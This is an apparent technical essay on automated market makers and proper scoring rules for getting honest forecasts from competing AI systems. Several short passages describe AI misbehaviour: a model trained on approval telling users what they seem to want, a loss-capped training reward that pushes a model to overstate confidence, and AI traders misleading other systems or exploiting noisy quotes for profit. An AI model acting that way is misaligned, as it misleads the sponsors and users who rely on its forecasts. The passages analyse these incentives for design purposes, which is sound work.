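# Designing automated market makers to elicit honest forecasts from competing AI systems

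## How an automated market maker pays for forecasts

Prediction markets trade contracts on future events, and the people who run them read the prices as forecasts. The basic contract, a security, pays a fixed amount (one dollar, say) if a stated outcome occurs and nothing if it doesn't. When a security on a March interest-rate cut costs 70 cents, traders collectively put the chance of a cut at roughly 70 percent. In many prediction markets people trade with one another, but an automated market maker is a program that takes the other side of every trade. It sets its price by a fixed formula, accepts any trade at that price, and raises the price as traders buy and lowers it as they sell. Well-informed traders can win money from the program, and the loss is covered by the sponsor, the person or organisation that set up the market to get the forecast.

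The traders here are AI systems, or the companies and people who operate them. A sponsor can put the same question to several of them. One may have a live news feed, another a firm's private sales records, and a third better training, and the sponsor doesn't know which to trust. Each may also gain by misreporting what it believes. A vendor might prefer bold forecasts because customers remember the ones that came true. A model rewarded in training for users' approval might lean towards the answer the user seems to want.

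The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in another Metaculus series. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, and chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.935).

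A sponsor has to choose which systems to combine, because combining all of them gives a much worse forecast. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots in the contest, that team finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. Past results help with the choice only where the new question resembles the old ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and lists conditional questions (if this party wins, how does the chance of a market crash change?) among those where researchers still have to learn how well forecasting skill transfers. A payment scheme that didn't require the sponsor to know which systems are the experts would therefore be useful.

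### Paying a single forecaster

Suppose first that the sponsor asks one system one question. A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The sponsor waits for the outcome and then pays according to a formula. The obvious formula, 100 dollars times the probability the system gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. If the system puts the chance of "yes" at 0.7, its expected payment is 58 dollars if it reports 0.7 and 70 dollars if it reports 1, so it does best by overstating its confidence.

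A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Write p for the forecaster's belief, r for its report, and sᵢ(r) for the payment when outcome i occurs. The rule is proper if

Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ(p) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ(r) for every report r,

which means that, by the forecaster's own lights, no report has a higher expected payment than the true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The economist Robin Hanson, whose papers *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) supply most of the machinery here, traces the two standard examples to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952:

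quadratic: sᵢ(r) = aᵢ + b(2rᵢ − Σₖ rₖ²)

logarithmic: sᵢ(r) = aᵢ + b ln rᵢ

The number b sets the size of the stakes, ln is the natural logarithm, and the constants aᵢ have no effect on incentives. If a forecaster believes the chance of yes on a yes/no question is p and reports r, the expected payment under the logarithmic rule is b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)] plus a constant. Its slope in r is b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is positive below r = p, zero there and negative above, so the expected payment is highest when the forecaster reports p. The same is true of the quadratic rule, where the slope is 4b(p − r).

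A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can give a forecaster little reason to be precise. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, give the example of someone who must choose between riding and walking across a campus when it may snow. Riding is worth 4 in any weather, while walking is worth 10 in clear weather and 2 in snow, so walking is better as long as the chance of snow is below three quarters. If a sponsor pays the forecaster whatever the resulting choice is worth, the rule is proper and the forecaster has no reason to lie. But a forecaster who believes the chance of snow is 0.3 earns just as much by reporting 0.1 or 0.7, since all three numbers lead to walking.

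All proper rules share one geometrical shape. Fix a report, and the expected payment plotted against the belief is a straight line, because it averages fixed payments with the beliefs as weights. Draw one such line for every possible report. The most that a forecaster can expect at each belief is the upper edge of the bundle, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex (it bends upwards). Properness means that the line for report r touches this edge at belief r. The converse holds too. As Wang and Yu set out, following Savage, any convex function G gives a proper rule if the sponsor pays along its tangents,

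sᵢ(r) = G(r) + ∇G(r) · (1ᵢ − r),

where 1ᵢ is the forecast that is certain of outcome i, and a strictly convex G gives a strictly proper rule. The vertical gap between the curve and the tangent is what a false report costs the forecaster on average.

The two standard rules differ in how much a forecaster should expect to lose by misreporting. Take b = 100. Under the quadratic rule, a report that is off by 0.1 costs an expected 2.0 dollars whatever the belief. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0.6 with a belief of 0.5 also costs an expected 2.0 dollars, but reporting 0.88 with a belief of 0.98 costs 7.0. The logarithmic rule therefore gives a stronger incentive for accuracy about near-certainties and rare events, which is often where a sponsor most wants it. However, its penalty is unbounded, so a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens owes an infinite amount.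 Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, note that a market built on this rule has to bar such reports.

### Letting the forecasters take turns

With several systems, the sponsor could score each one separately but would still lack a single forecast. The sponsor could merge the forecasts with a formula, but Hanson cites a result that a formula meeting any two of three reasonable-looking conditions must simply return one contributor's forecast. The conditions are that events independent in every individual forecast stay independent in the merged one, that merging and then updating on news gives the same answer as updating first, and that merging still works the same way after someone drops a variable.

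An ordinary prediction market produces one number because traders see the price and revise their views, but it needs traders on both sides. If one system has the sales records and the others know they have no information, nobody will trade with it and the price never reflects the records. Milgrom and Stokey argue that even when there are many traders, rational ones should refuse to speculate against each other. Without a subsidy, one trader's gain is another's loss, so an offer to trade suggests that the other side has better information.

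Hanson's answer was to let forecasters share one scoring rule in sequence. The market always holds a current forecast, which starts wherever the sponsor sets it. Anyone may replace it at any time. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one, so that if outcome i occurs the trader's profit is

sᵢ(new) − sᵢ(old).

This is a market scoring rule. A single user faces an ordinary scoring rule plus a constant that the user cannot change. With many users, the rule works as a market maker, because anyone who raises the probability of one outcome and lowers that of another has in effect bet on the first. The Milgrom and Stokey argument does not apply, because the sponsor's subsidy lets traders as a group make a profit. Using the logarithmic score gives the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), under which the profit is b ln(new probability / old probability),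 where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurred.

The proof that this elicits honest forecasts is short. Take a trader with belief p who will trade once and who is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit. Its expected profit is

Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ(new) − Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ(old).

The old forecast was in place before the trader arrived, so the second sum is fixed, and the trader can change only the first by choosing the new forecast. The first sum is the expected payment under an ordinary scoring rule. If the rule is strictly proper, this sum is largest only when the new forecast equals p, so the trader moves the price to p, its belief.

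The same expression shows that a trader whose belief differs from the price can expect a profit from moving the price to that belief, while leaving the price alone yields zero. For the LMSR the expected profit is b Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/oldᵢ), which is b times a standard measure of how far apart two forecasts are. This profit also limits how much a trader will spend on research. Suppose the price is 0.5, a system has no view of its own, and a database search would shift its belief to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance. With b = 100, either result gives an expected profit of 8.2 dollars, so the search is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

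### Three models and one question

Suppose three models trade on a yes/no question with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.5. Model A moves the price to 0.7, model B moves it down to 0.6, and model C moves it up to 0.8. Then trading stops.

| Trader | Price before | Price after | Profit if yes | Profit if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.7 | +33.6 | −51.1 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.6 | −15.4 | +28.8 |
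| Model C | 0.6 | 0.8 | +28.8 | −69.3 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 |

Model A's entry under "yes" is 100 ln(0.7/0.5), and its entry under "no" is 100 ln(0.3/0.5), since the probability of no fell from 0.5 to 0.3. A trader who pays 51.1 dollars for 84.7 securities that each pay one dollar on yes would make the same profit or loss in each outcome. Reporting a probability is therefore equivalent to buying securities, and a cost function, the formula that prices any purchase directly, gives the same figures.

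The totals in the bottom row depend only on the first and last prices. If the answer is yes, the sponsor pays out 100 ln(0.7/0.5) + 100 ln(0.6/0.7) + 100 ln(0.8/0.6) dollars. The intermediate prices cancel, leaving 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0. If the answer is no, the total is 100 ln(0.2/0.5), and the sponsor takes in 91.6 dollars. The sponsor would have paid or received the same amount if thirty models had moved the price up and down between 0.5 and 0.8, as long as it started at 0.5 and ended at 0.8. So the sponsor can open the market to any number of systems without budgeting for each of them, and a system gains nothing by splitting one trade into ten, provided nobody else trades in between.

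The sponsor profits when the forecast turns out badly, but it still pays on average if the forecast probability is right. If 0.8 is the right probability, the sponsor pays 47.0 dollars with chance 0.8 and receives 91.6 dollars with chance 0.2, so moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 costs it an average of 19.3 dollars. Hanson points out that a sponsor minimises this expected cost by opening the market at its own best guess, because then it pays only for what it did not already believe. The sponsor's largest possible loss is also capped, at an amount that depends on the pricing rule.

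Model C expects to profit most by trading honestly. Suppose it believes the probability of yes is 0.8 and finds the price at 0.6. It expects a profit of 9.2 dollars from moving the price to 0.8, compared with 6.6 dollars from stopping at 0.7 and 4.7 dollars from exaggerating to 0.9. These figures are averages calculated from C's own belief. An honest trade can still lose money on any single question, as model B's does if the answer is yes.

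A system that adds nothing to the price earns nothing, which is a harder test than most forecasting contests set. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with elite human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *The copier line* analyzes that benchmark's market questions and compares forecasters with the market price instead. It found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price available to them and that none demonstrably beat it, though a forecaster may have beaten it by too little for the test to detect. A sponsor who opens a market at a good public price should probably expect many capable systems to gain nothing from trading, or to lose. Systems can earn much more where no such price exists and the market opens at an uninformed 0.5.

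### What "honest" and "profit" mean for an AI system

A trade is honest here if the price after it equals the trader's belief. An honest trade can still be inaccurate. All three models above may have traded honestly, though at most one of the prices 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 can be the right probability. A model could also trade honestly while attaching a misleading explanation, and the payment would be the same. The proof requires a belief only to be a probability that the system uses to compare trades, and does not depend on whether a language model has beliefs in any richer sense. But the sponsor cannot directly observe the probability a system uses, so honesty is much easier to prove for an idealised trader than to confirm in a real one.

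The belief in question is the one the trader holds after seeing the current price. When model B finds the price at 0.7, it should account for what information A might have had before it settles on 0.6. If C ignores both of them, its 0.8 is an honest report of its private opinion, but the market has pooled no information. Chen and Vaughan describe the hope that traders update on market activity and that the price eventually converges to their collective belief, but the one-trade proof does not establish this.

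Profit can matter to an AI system in three ways. In the simplest, its operator keeps the money and so has good reason to choose a model, data and instructions that lead to good trades. This incentive doesn't depend on the model's own aims. Tournaments already use a similar incentive, with prizes in place of market profits. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a round in which outside bot makers competed for a pool of 50,000 dollars.

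Profit can also serve as the reward in training. Developers let the model trade on many questions and adjust it so that profitable behaviour becomes more frequent. The proof then describes the behaviour that training pushes towards, though a particular model may fall well short of it. A seemingly harmless change to the reward can turn a strictly proper rule into one that rewards overclaiming. Suppose the developers capped losses at 50 dollars to keep extreme values out of the training data. Model C, whose belief is 0.8 when the price is 0.6, would then risk 50 dollars whether it moved the price to 0.8 or almost to 1. Its expected reward would be 13.0 at the honest price and close to 30.9 near certainty.

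Or someone may instruct the model to make as much profit as it can. The money is then a number in a prompt, and whether the model acts like a profit-maximiser depends on how well it follows the instruction and how well it calculates. That has to be tested in experiments with the models, because mathematics can't settle it.

### What the proof takes for granted

The argument assumed that the system trades once, is risk-neutral, has enough money, and has no stake outside the market, and that the sponsor can reliably establish the outcome. A working design has to pass a check on each assumption, because it is easy to construct examples of failure.

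The proof depends on the trader having no influence over the forecast it replaces. A system that will trade again can influence a forecast that it later replaces, for instance by misleading the other systems and then correcting the price at a profit. Whether this strategy is profitable overall depends on what information each system has and the order in which they trade.

Risk-averse traders stop trading before the price reaches their belief. Suppose model C's operator has 100 dollars and values money logarithmically, so that losing half its wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. If its belief is 0.8 and the price is 0.6, it does best by moving the price to about 0.705. The sponsor can't distinguish this trader from a risk-neutral one that believes 0.705. Hanson mentions an old remedy, which is to pay traders in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A trader who prefers winning to losing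 then values each ticket equally and behaves as if risk-neutral. Systems trained on average reward may be close to risk-neutral anyway, as may an operator who spreads small stakes over thousands of questions.

A trader's budget imposes a similar limit. A trader that can avoid paying its debts has the same incentive as the model with the cut-off losses, so Hanson requires each trader to deposit the most it could lose, which is 51.1, 15.4 and 69.3 dollars for the three models. If model C has only 20 dollars, it can move the price from 0.6 only to about 0.673. On a yes/no question, an underfunded trader still moves the price towards its belief. With more than two outcomes, it may not move the prices directly towards its beliefs. Fortnow and Sami (2012) proved in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* that, under reasonable conditions, no market scoring rule guarantees that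 it will.

If a risk-neutral operator holds a separate bet on the same event and cannot influence the event, the honest price is still its best choice, because the bet adds a fixed amount to its expected wealth. The operator has a reason to misreport if it gains from the price itself, for example because the sponsor will award a contract based on it. It also has a reason if money is worth more to it in one outcome than in the other, which is why Hanson includes event-independent utility among the conditions for honest reporting. For example, the question might be whether the operator's own firm will run short of cash. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the firm in that event, an operator that believes the probability is 0.6 will set the price at 0.75.

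Last, somebody must be able to determine the outcome. Hanson assumes that people can verify it afterwards "with little controversy", but Alexander complains that existing prediction markets fall short of this, with traders constantly gaming the wording of questions. Settlement errors affect the price because traders forecast the ruling that determines their pay. If the sponsor's judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, a trader who is 80 percent sure of yes will profitably move the price to 0.74, an honest forecast of the ruling.

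## Choosing the cost function and capping the loss

Trading software usually works in quantities and money rather than forecasts. A trader asks what 50 securities would cost, pays, and holds them until the question settles. The cost function that prices these purchases also determines the sponsor's maximum loss, so the sponsor has to choose the function before the market opens.

### From quantities to prices

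Suppose a question has N possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, and the market maker trades one security on each. It keeps a running count q = (q₁, …, q_N) of the securities that traders hold, with negative numbers where they have sold more than they bought. The cost function C turns this list into a single number. A trader who wants a further r = (r₁, …, r_N) securities, with negative entries for sales, pays

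C(q + r) − C(q).

The price of the security on outcome i is the cost per security of a tiny purchase, which is the slope of C as qᵢ increases: pᵢ = ∂C/∂qᵢ. The N prices together form the gradient of C.

Many functions would give prices that make no sense as probabilities. Chen and Vaughan prove that prices always exist, are never negative and always add up to 1 exactly when C meets three conditions:

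- C is differentiable, so that it has a slope everywhere.
- C is increasing, so that adding securities never lowers it.
- Adding k to every quantity adds k to C.

If the last condition fails, traders can make money without knowing anything. A set containing one security on each outcome always pays exactly 1 dollar. If the prices add up to 0.95, a trader can buy the set for about 95 cents and collect the dollar, and if they add up to 1.05, it can sell the set instead. If C decreases somewhere, some price is negative there, and the market maker pays traders to take a security that can never cost them anything.

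Traders get no such free money where C is merely not differentiable. At a point where C has an upward kink, the market maker charges more per share for a small purchase than it pays for a small sale, and a trader whose belief lies between the two prices does nothing. Dealers who want to make money create this gap deliberately. *Optimal Automated Market Makers* (Curry, Fan and Parkes, 2024) studies profit-seeking market makers, whose best designs include such a gap because some traders are better informed than the market maker. A sponsor who wants forecasts should avoid the gap, because a trader who stays out reveals very little.

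C should also be convex, so that buying a security never lowers its price. Otherwise a trader with one fixed belief might expect to profit both from buying a security and from selling it, and the sponsor could not infer the belief from the trade.

The LMSR meets all these conditions. Its cost function and prices are

C(q) = b ln Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b),  pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b).

In the previous section, model A moved a yes/no market from 0.5 to 0.7 at b = 100. To make the same trade with the cost function, it buys 84.7 securities on yes. The market opens at q = (0, 0), where C = 100 ln 2 = 69.3. The purchase raises C to 100 ln(exp(0.847) + 1) = 120.4, so model A pays 120.4 − 69.3 = 51.1 dollars, and the price of yes rises to 0.7. Its profit is 33.6 dollars if the answer is yes and −51.1 if it is no, as under the scoring rule. Selling 84.7 securities on no for 33.6 dollars would give model A the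 same profit or loss in both cases.

### Why the two descriptions agree

The match is not special to the logarithm. To see why, it helps to write the cost function in another way, its dual form:

C(q) = sup over p of [p · q − R(p)].

Here p ranges over all possible forecasts, p · q is short for Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, "sup" means the largest value the bracket can take (or approach), and R is a convex function. Chen and Vaughan show that every convex C meeting the three conditions has this form, and that the current market price is the forecast p that maximizes the bracket.

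The term p · q is what the market maker would owe on average if p were the right forecast. On its own, it would be largest when p put all the probability on the outcome that had sold most, so one small purchase could swing a price from 0 to 1. Subtracting R(p), known as a regulariser in the theory of learning algorithms, penalises extreme forecasts and so makes prices move gradually. R(p) is b Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ for the LMSR and b Σ pᵢ² for the market built on the quadratic score.

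Both are familiar from the scoring rules. R(p) is the expected payment to an honest forecaster with belief p, the same convex curve whose tangents define the payments. The proof of the equivalence follows from this in a few lines. At the best p, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing. So, as long as all prices are positive, qᵢ − ∂R/∂pᵢ must be the same number λ for every outcome. Substitute qᵢ = ∂R/∂pᵢ + λ into C(q) = p · q − R(p). Because the probabilities add up to 1, λ cancels, leaving

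qᵢ − C(q) = R(p) + ∂R/∂pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂R/∂pⱼ.

The right-hand side is the tangent formula for the score sᵢ(p). If outcome i occurs, a trader who moves the market from q to q′ makes (q′ᵢ − qᵢ) − [C(q′) − C(q)]. This therefore equals sᵢ(p′) − sᵢ(p), the trader's profit under the market scoring rule.

Chen and Vaughan match strictly proper scoring rules one-to-one with convex cost functions. The scoring rules must have differentiable scores and meet a mild condition on where scores may be infinite, and the cost functions must have a strictly convex, differentiable R. A trade earns the same profit under a scoring rule and its matching cost function whenever all prices are positive before and after the trade. A sponsor can thus pick a scoring rule for its incentives and implement the matching cost function, and the proof that a trader who trades once will report honestly still holds.

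### The most the sponsor can lose

The dual form gives the cap on the loss almost immediately. Let the market open at q = 0. If outcome i occurs, the market maker pays out qᵢ and has taken in C(q) − C(0). Since C(q) is the largest value of the bracket over all forecasts, it is at least as large as the value at the forecast 1ᵢ, which is certain of outcome i. So C(q) ≥ qᵢ − R(1ᵢ). Also, C(0) = −min R. Putting these together,

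loss = qᵢ − C(q) + C(0) ≤ R(1ᵢ) − min R.

This argument doesn't depend on what the traders know or want, so the cap holds even if they collude, one operator runs all of them, or they know the answer in advance.

For the LMSR, R is 0 when the forecast is certain and lowest, at −b ln N, when all N outcomes are equally likely. If the market opens with uniform prices, the worst-case loss is therefore b ln N. With b = 100, that is 69.3 dollars for a yes/no question, 230.3 for ten outcomes and 690.8 for a thousand. The sponsor pays close to this only if traders push the price of the true outcome close to 1. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows that the loss falls short of the cap by at least a measure of the distance between the final prices and the truth. For the LMSR, the loss is exactly b ln(N pᵢ), where pᵢ is the final price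 of the outcome that occurred.

A sponsor with an opinion can open the market at chosen prices pᵢ by setting the starting quantities to b ln pᵢ. (*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also uses an LMSR with a starting state that the designer specifies.) The cap is then b ln(1/p), where p is the opening price of the least likely outcome, so following Hanson's advice to open at one's own best guess can raise the cap. Suppose the sponsor thinks yes has a 95 percent chance, and b = 100. If the market opens at 0.95, the cap is 299.6 dollars, but the sponsor expects to lose at most 19.9 dollars on average, even if the traders discover the answer for certain. If the market opens at 0.5, the cap is only 69.3 dollars, but the sponsor expects to pay 49.5 dollars just for the traders to move the price to the 0.95 it already believed. Opening at the best guess seems right for a sponsor running hundreds of questions,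 because the rare large losses can average out. A sponsor with one question and a hard budget may prefer a price closer to 0.5.

For the quadratic rule, R is b when the forecast gives one outcome probability 1, and b/N when the forecast is uniform. The worst-case loss from a uniform opening is therefore b(N − 1)/N, which is below b for any number of outcomes. A non-uniform opening can raise the worst-case loss, but never above 2b.

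At equal b, this cap is lower than the logarithmic market's b ln N, but the two b's are comparable only on a yes/no question. There, both markets respond equally to a small trade at 0.5, and with b = 100 the quadratic cap is 50 dollars against 69.3. With a thousand equally likely outcomes and the same b, buying one security lifts its price from 0.001 to about 0.00101 in the logarithmic market and to about 0.006 in the quadratic one. To reduce its price response to that of the logarithmic market, the quadratic market would need b = 50,000, and its cap would be 49,950 dollars instead of 690.8.

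### Prices near 0 and 1

The choice of rule matters most when the answer is nearly certain. This comparison includes a third rule, the constant-product market maker, because many cryptocurrency exchanges already use it. It holds a stock of two assets and accepts any swap that leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. Wang and Yu present a result by Frongillo and others that such exchanges can be described as cost-function markets. On a yes/no question, the matching score is −k√((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome and k sets the scale. With b = k = 100, a small trade at 0.5 moves the price by the same amount in all three markets. The figures below are in dollars.

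| | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Constant-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss, opening at 0.5 | 50.0 | 69.3 | 100.0 |
| Worst-case loss, opening at 0.99 | 196.0 | 460.5 | 995.0 |
| Deposit needed to move the price from 0.99 to 0.999 | 3.6 | 230.3 | 2,165.7 |
| Expected profit from that move if 0.999 is right | 0.016 | 0.67 | 4.71 |

Moving the price from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the stated chance of "no" to a tenth. If "no" means that a dam fails, the sponsor would care a good deal about that correction. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who knows the price should be 0.999 earns less than two cents for correcting it, which will hardly cover the cost of running a large model. The logarithmic rule pays about 40 times as much, but the trader has to lock up 230 dollars to earn 67 cents. The constant-product rule pays even more but requires a deposit that many operators would refuse to make.

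LMSR prices never reach 0 or 1, because an exponential is never zero, but quadratic prices can. At b = 100, a trader with 150 dollars can move a quadratic yes/no market from 0.5 to 1, which leaves the sponsor with a forecast that rules out the other outcome.

A programmer can also implement the quadratic market incorrectly. The textbook price formula, 1/N + qᵢ/(2b) − Σⱼqⱼ/(2bN), gives negative prices for the other securities if traders keep buying one, and the next trader can then take a riskless profit. The dual form avoids this because it allows only prices that form a valid probability distribution, so a price that reaches 0 can't fall further. But then the market no longer matches the scoring rule. Suppose the price of yes has reached 1 and a trader buys 50 more securities on yes at a dollar each. The market maker must now give away 50 securities on no before the price will move again.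 A sensible trader wouldn't pay a full dollar, but a language model that rounds its confidence up to 100 percent might.

With three or more outcomes, the rules also differ in how a trade changes the prices of outcomes the trader has no view on. Suppose the prices are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a trader buys the first security until its price is 0.8. In the LMSR, the other two prices halve to 0.15 and 0.05, so the second outcome is still three times as likely as the third. In the quadratic market, both fall by 0.1, to 0.2 and 0, which gives the third outcome a probability of zero even though the trader expressed no view on it.

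### Questions with too many outcomes to list

Sponsors often ask logically related questions. For example, a sponsor who wants to know how suppliers A, B and C will rank on delivery times next year might ask which of each pair will do better. Three separate yes/no markets could settle at 0.8 for "A beats B", 0.8 for "B beats C" and 0.8 for "C beats A". Each price is plausible alone, but the three are inconsistent because any ranking makes only one or two of the statements true. A trader who sold a little of each security would collect $2.40 per set and pay out at most $2.

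Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, derive the form a market for such linked securities must take. They begin with path independence, which requires a bundle to cost the same however the trader splits up the purchase. This alone implies that a cost function exists. They then add four conditions: prices must exist at every point, buying a bundle must never make it cheaper, no trade may guarantee a profit, and a trader must be able to bring the prices as close as it likes to its own expectations.

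These four conditions hold exactly when C is convex and differentiable and its reachable prices are the possible averages of the securities' payoffs, except possibly on the boundary. In the supplier example, the ranking A, B, C pays (1, 1, 0) on "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", respectively. The six possible rankings together produce every combination of zeros and ones except (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Their weighted averages are all the lists of three prices between 0 and 1 whose sum lies between 1 and 2. If the market could quote prices outside this region, some bundle would cost less than it pays in every ranking. If the market could not reach part of the region, a trader whose expectations lay there could not express them.

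The designer can then build the cost function from the dual form, letting p range over this region instead of over all forecasts. The loss bound becomes the largest value of R at any outcome's payoffs minus the smallest value of R in the region.

Abernethy and colleagues give the example of a satellite that could land anywhere on earth. There are infinitely many outcomes, but their market offers only three securities, one for each coordinate of the landing point. With a quadratic R of scale λ, the sponsor loses at most λ, whereas the bound b ln N grows without limit as N increases. But the prices reveal only the average of the landing points that traders expect, which may lie deep inside the earth if traders are split between two oceans.

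The same 2010 paper warns against making the region too small, because the sponsor's loss has no limit if any outcome's payoffs lie outside it. For example, a sponsor worried about overconfident models might design a cost function whose prices never go above 0.95. Once yes is certain, traders can buy as many securities as they like for 95 cents each and collect a dollar on every one. The safe alternative is to run an ordinary LMSR and refuse any trade that would take the price past 0.95, which keeps the sponsor's loss capped.

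Making the region too large does much less harm. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the loss cap still holds as long as the opening prices are consistent. Traders can find riskless profits, but only after another trader has made the prices inconsistent, and that trader bears the cost.

### The work of computing a price

An LMSR over all the rankings at once would also keep the suppliers' prices consistent and spread information between markets. If the six rankings start equally likely and a trader pushes the price of "A beats B" from 0.5 to 0.8, the price of "A beats C" rises from 0.5 to 0.6 without anyone trading it, because evidence that A is good makes both outcomes more likely. With b = 100, the loss is capped at 100 ln 6 = 179.2 dollars, compared with 207.9 dollars for three separate markets.

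Most of the computation goes into finding the price. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (Hossain, Wang and Yu, 2024) gives the cost of s securities on any event whose current price is P as b ln(P exp(s/b) + 1 − P), which is quick to compute. But P is a sum over every outcome in which the event happens. If the outcomes are rankings of suppliers, there are 6 for three suppliers, 3,628,800 for ten, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty, which is too many to add up after every trade.

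There is often no known shortcut for computing the sum. Abernethy and colleagues list earlier results showing that LMSR prices are #P-hard for pairwise bets on rankings, and also for bets that two of many yes/no events both happen. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

Other kinds of security are much easier to price. Hossain and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on the securities' VC dimension, the size of the largest group of outcomes from which the securities can select every possible subset. For intervals on a number line it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. If the VC dimension stays bounded as the number of outcomes grows, the market maker can price a trade without visiting every outcome. If it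 grows without limit, as it does for pairwise bets on longer and longer rankings, every algorithm must do work roughly proportional to the number of outcomes.

The method is simple for bets on intervals. The program repeatedly halves the range of possible values and stores a total for each block. In one of the paper's examples, a market on the S&P 500 share index has 2²⁰ possible values, a little over a million. Any interval is a union of at most about 40 blocks, so computing a price takes dozens of steps instead of a million. For bets on two quantities at once, the running time of the paper's LMSR method grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. The quadratic rule is far faster there, but the paper uses the formula for it that allows negative prices.

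When exact prices are too hard to compute, the designer can estimate them by random sampling. Yahoo's play-money market Predictalot did this for a basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible results. Abernethy and colleagues point out that a sampled price changes from one request to the next even when nobody has traded, so traders can wait for an error in their favour. An AI system that can request a thousand quotes a minute would presumably exploit this much more thoroughly than human traders could.

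The alternative is a purpose-built market with a slightly enlarged price region. For pairwise bets, Abernethy and colleagues require only that the prices for every group of three items sum to between 1 and 2, as in the supplier example. Twenty items give 1,140 such groups, which standard optimisation software can handle. Megiddo showed that these constraints exclude exactly the inconsistent prices for up to four items, but a counterexample with thirteen shows that they can miss inconsistencies in longer rankings. The sponsor's loss cap is unaffected, but the final prices may match no possible set of beliefs unless a trader has profited by correcting them.

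Even when computing is easy, the loss cap b ln N grows as the outcomes become finer. For intervals, Wang and Yu describe running several LMSRs on the same quantity, for example one each for quarters, weeks and days, with a smaller b at each finer level. If the market at level k has 2ᵏ outcomes and liquidity b/k³, the caps add up to less than 1.15b however many levels there are. The program then has to trade between the levels to keep their prices consistent. In simulations with a fixed budget split equally between a coarse and a fine market, prices converged quickly at the coarse level and the sponsor still got a fine-grained forecast.

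### Which market to build

For a single question with a handful of outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the best default. It rewards accuracy about unlikely events, a trade on one outcome doesn't change the relative odds of the others, and no trader can drive a price to zero. The quadratic rule makes sense when traders have little money to deposit and the sponsor doesn't need to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. A constant-product market is harder to justify for forecasting unless the software is already in place, because it has the highest loss cap of the three and requires enormous deposits from traders when prices are near certainty.

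For a group of linked questions, separate markets are easy to explain and audit, but their prices can contradict one another and a trade in one doesn't update the rest. A single LMSR over all combinations of answers fixes both problems, and for yes/no questions it doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum loss. Ten separate markets at b = 100 can lose up to 10 × 100 ln 2 = 693 dollars. One joint market has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes and can lose up to 100 ln 1,024, also 693 dollars, and a trade on one question moves that question's price exactly as it would in a separate market. An ordinary computer can sum over a million outcomes quickly, so a sponsor with up to about twenty yes/no questions has little reason to use separate markets. With more questions, the sponsor should either restrict the securities to a kind that the LMSR can price quickly, such as intervals, or accept a purpose-built market whose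 prices reveal only the average payoff of each security on offer.

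## Setting the liquidity

In a logarithmic market, the sponsor's worst-case loss is proportional to the liquidity parameter b, which also determines how far each purchase moves the price and how much a well-informed trader can earn. A very small b keeps the potential loss low but lets one careless model swing the price, while a very large b makes the market expensive for the sponsor and the price hardly moves.

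### What b controls

Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb a trade without much change in price. In a cost-function market the price is the slope of C, so liquidity is lower where C curves more sharply. In a yes/no LMSR the price p rises by p(1 − p)/b per security bought. At a price of 0.5, buying one security raises the price by a quarter of a cent when b = 100 and by two and a half cents when b = 10.

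Curvature also makes large purchases more expensive. When model A moved the price from 0.5 to 0.7, it paid 51.1 dollars for securities that would have cost 42.4 dollars at the opening price. The extra 8.7 dollars is slippage, the added cost to a trader when its own trade moves the price.

With three or more outcomes, a single purchase moves several prices, and *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning* (2023) argues that only a full matrix can describe the liquidity. In an LMSR with b = 100 and prices of 60, 30 and 10 cents, buying one security on the first outcome raises its price by 0.24 cents and lowers the other two by 0.18 and 0.06 cents. Doubling b halves all three changes, so one number is still enough to tune an LMSR.

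Traders usually have a sum of money in mind, and a short derivation shows how far it takes them. In a yes/no market the price of "no" is exp(q_no/b) divided by exp(q_yes/b) + exp(q_no/b). That denominator equals exp(C/b), so

1 − p = exp((q_no − C)/b).

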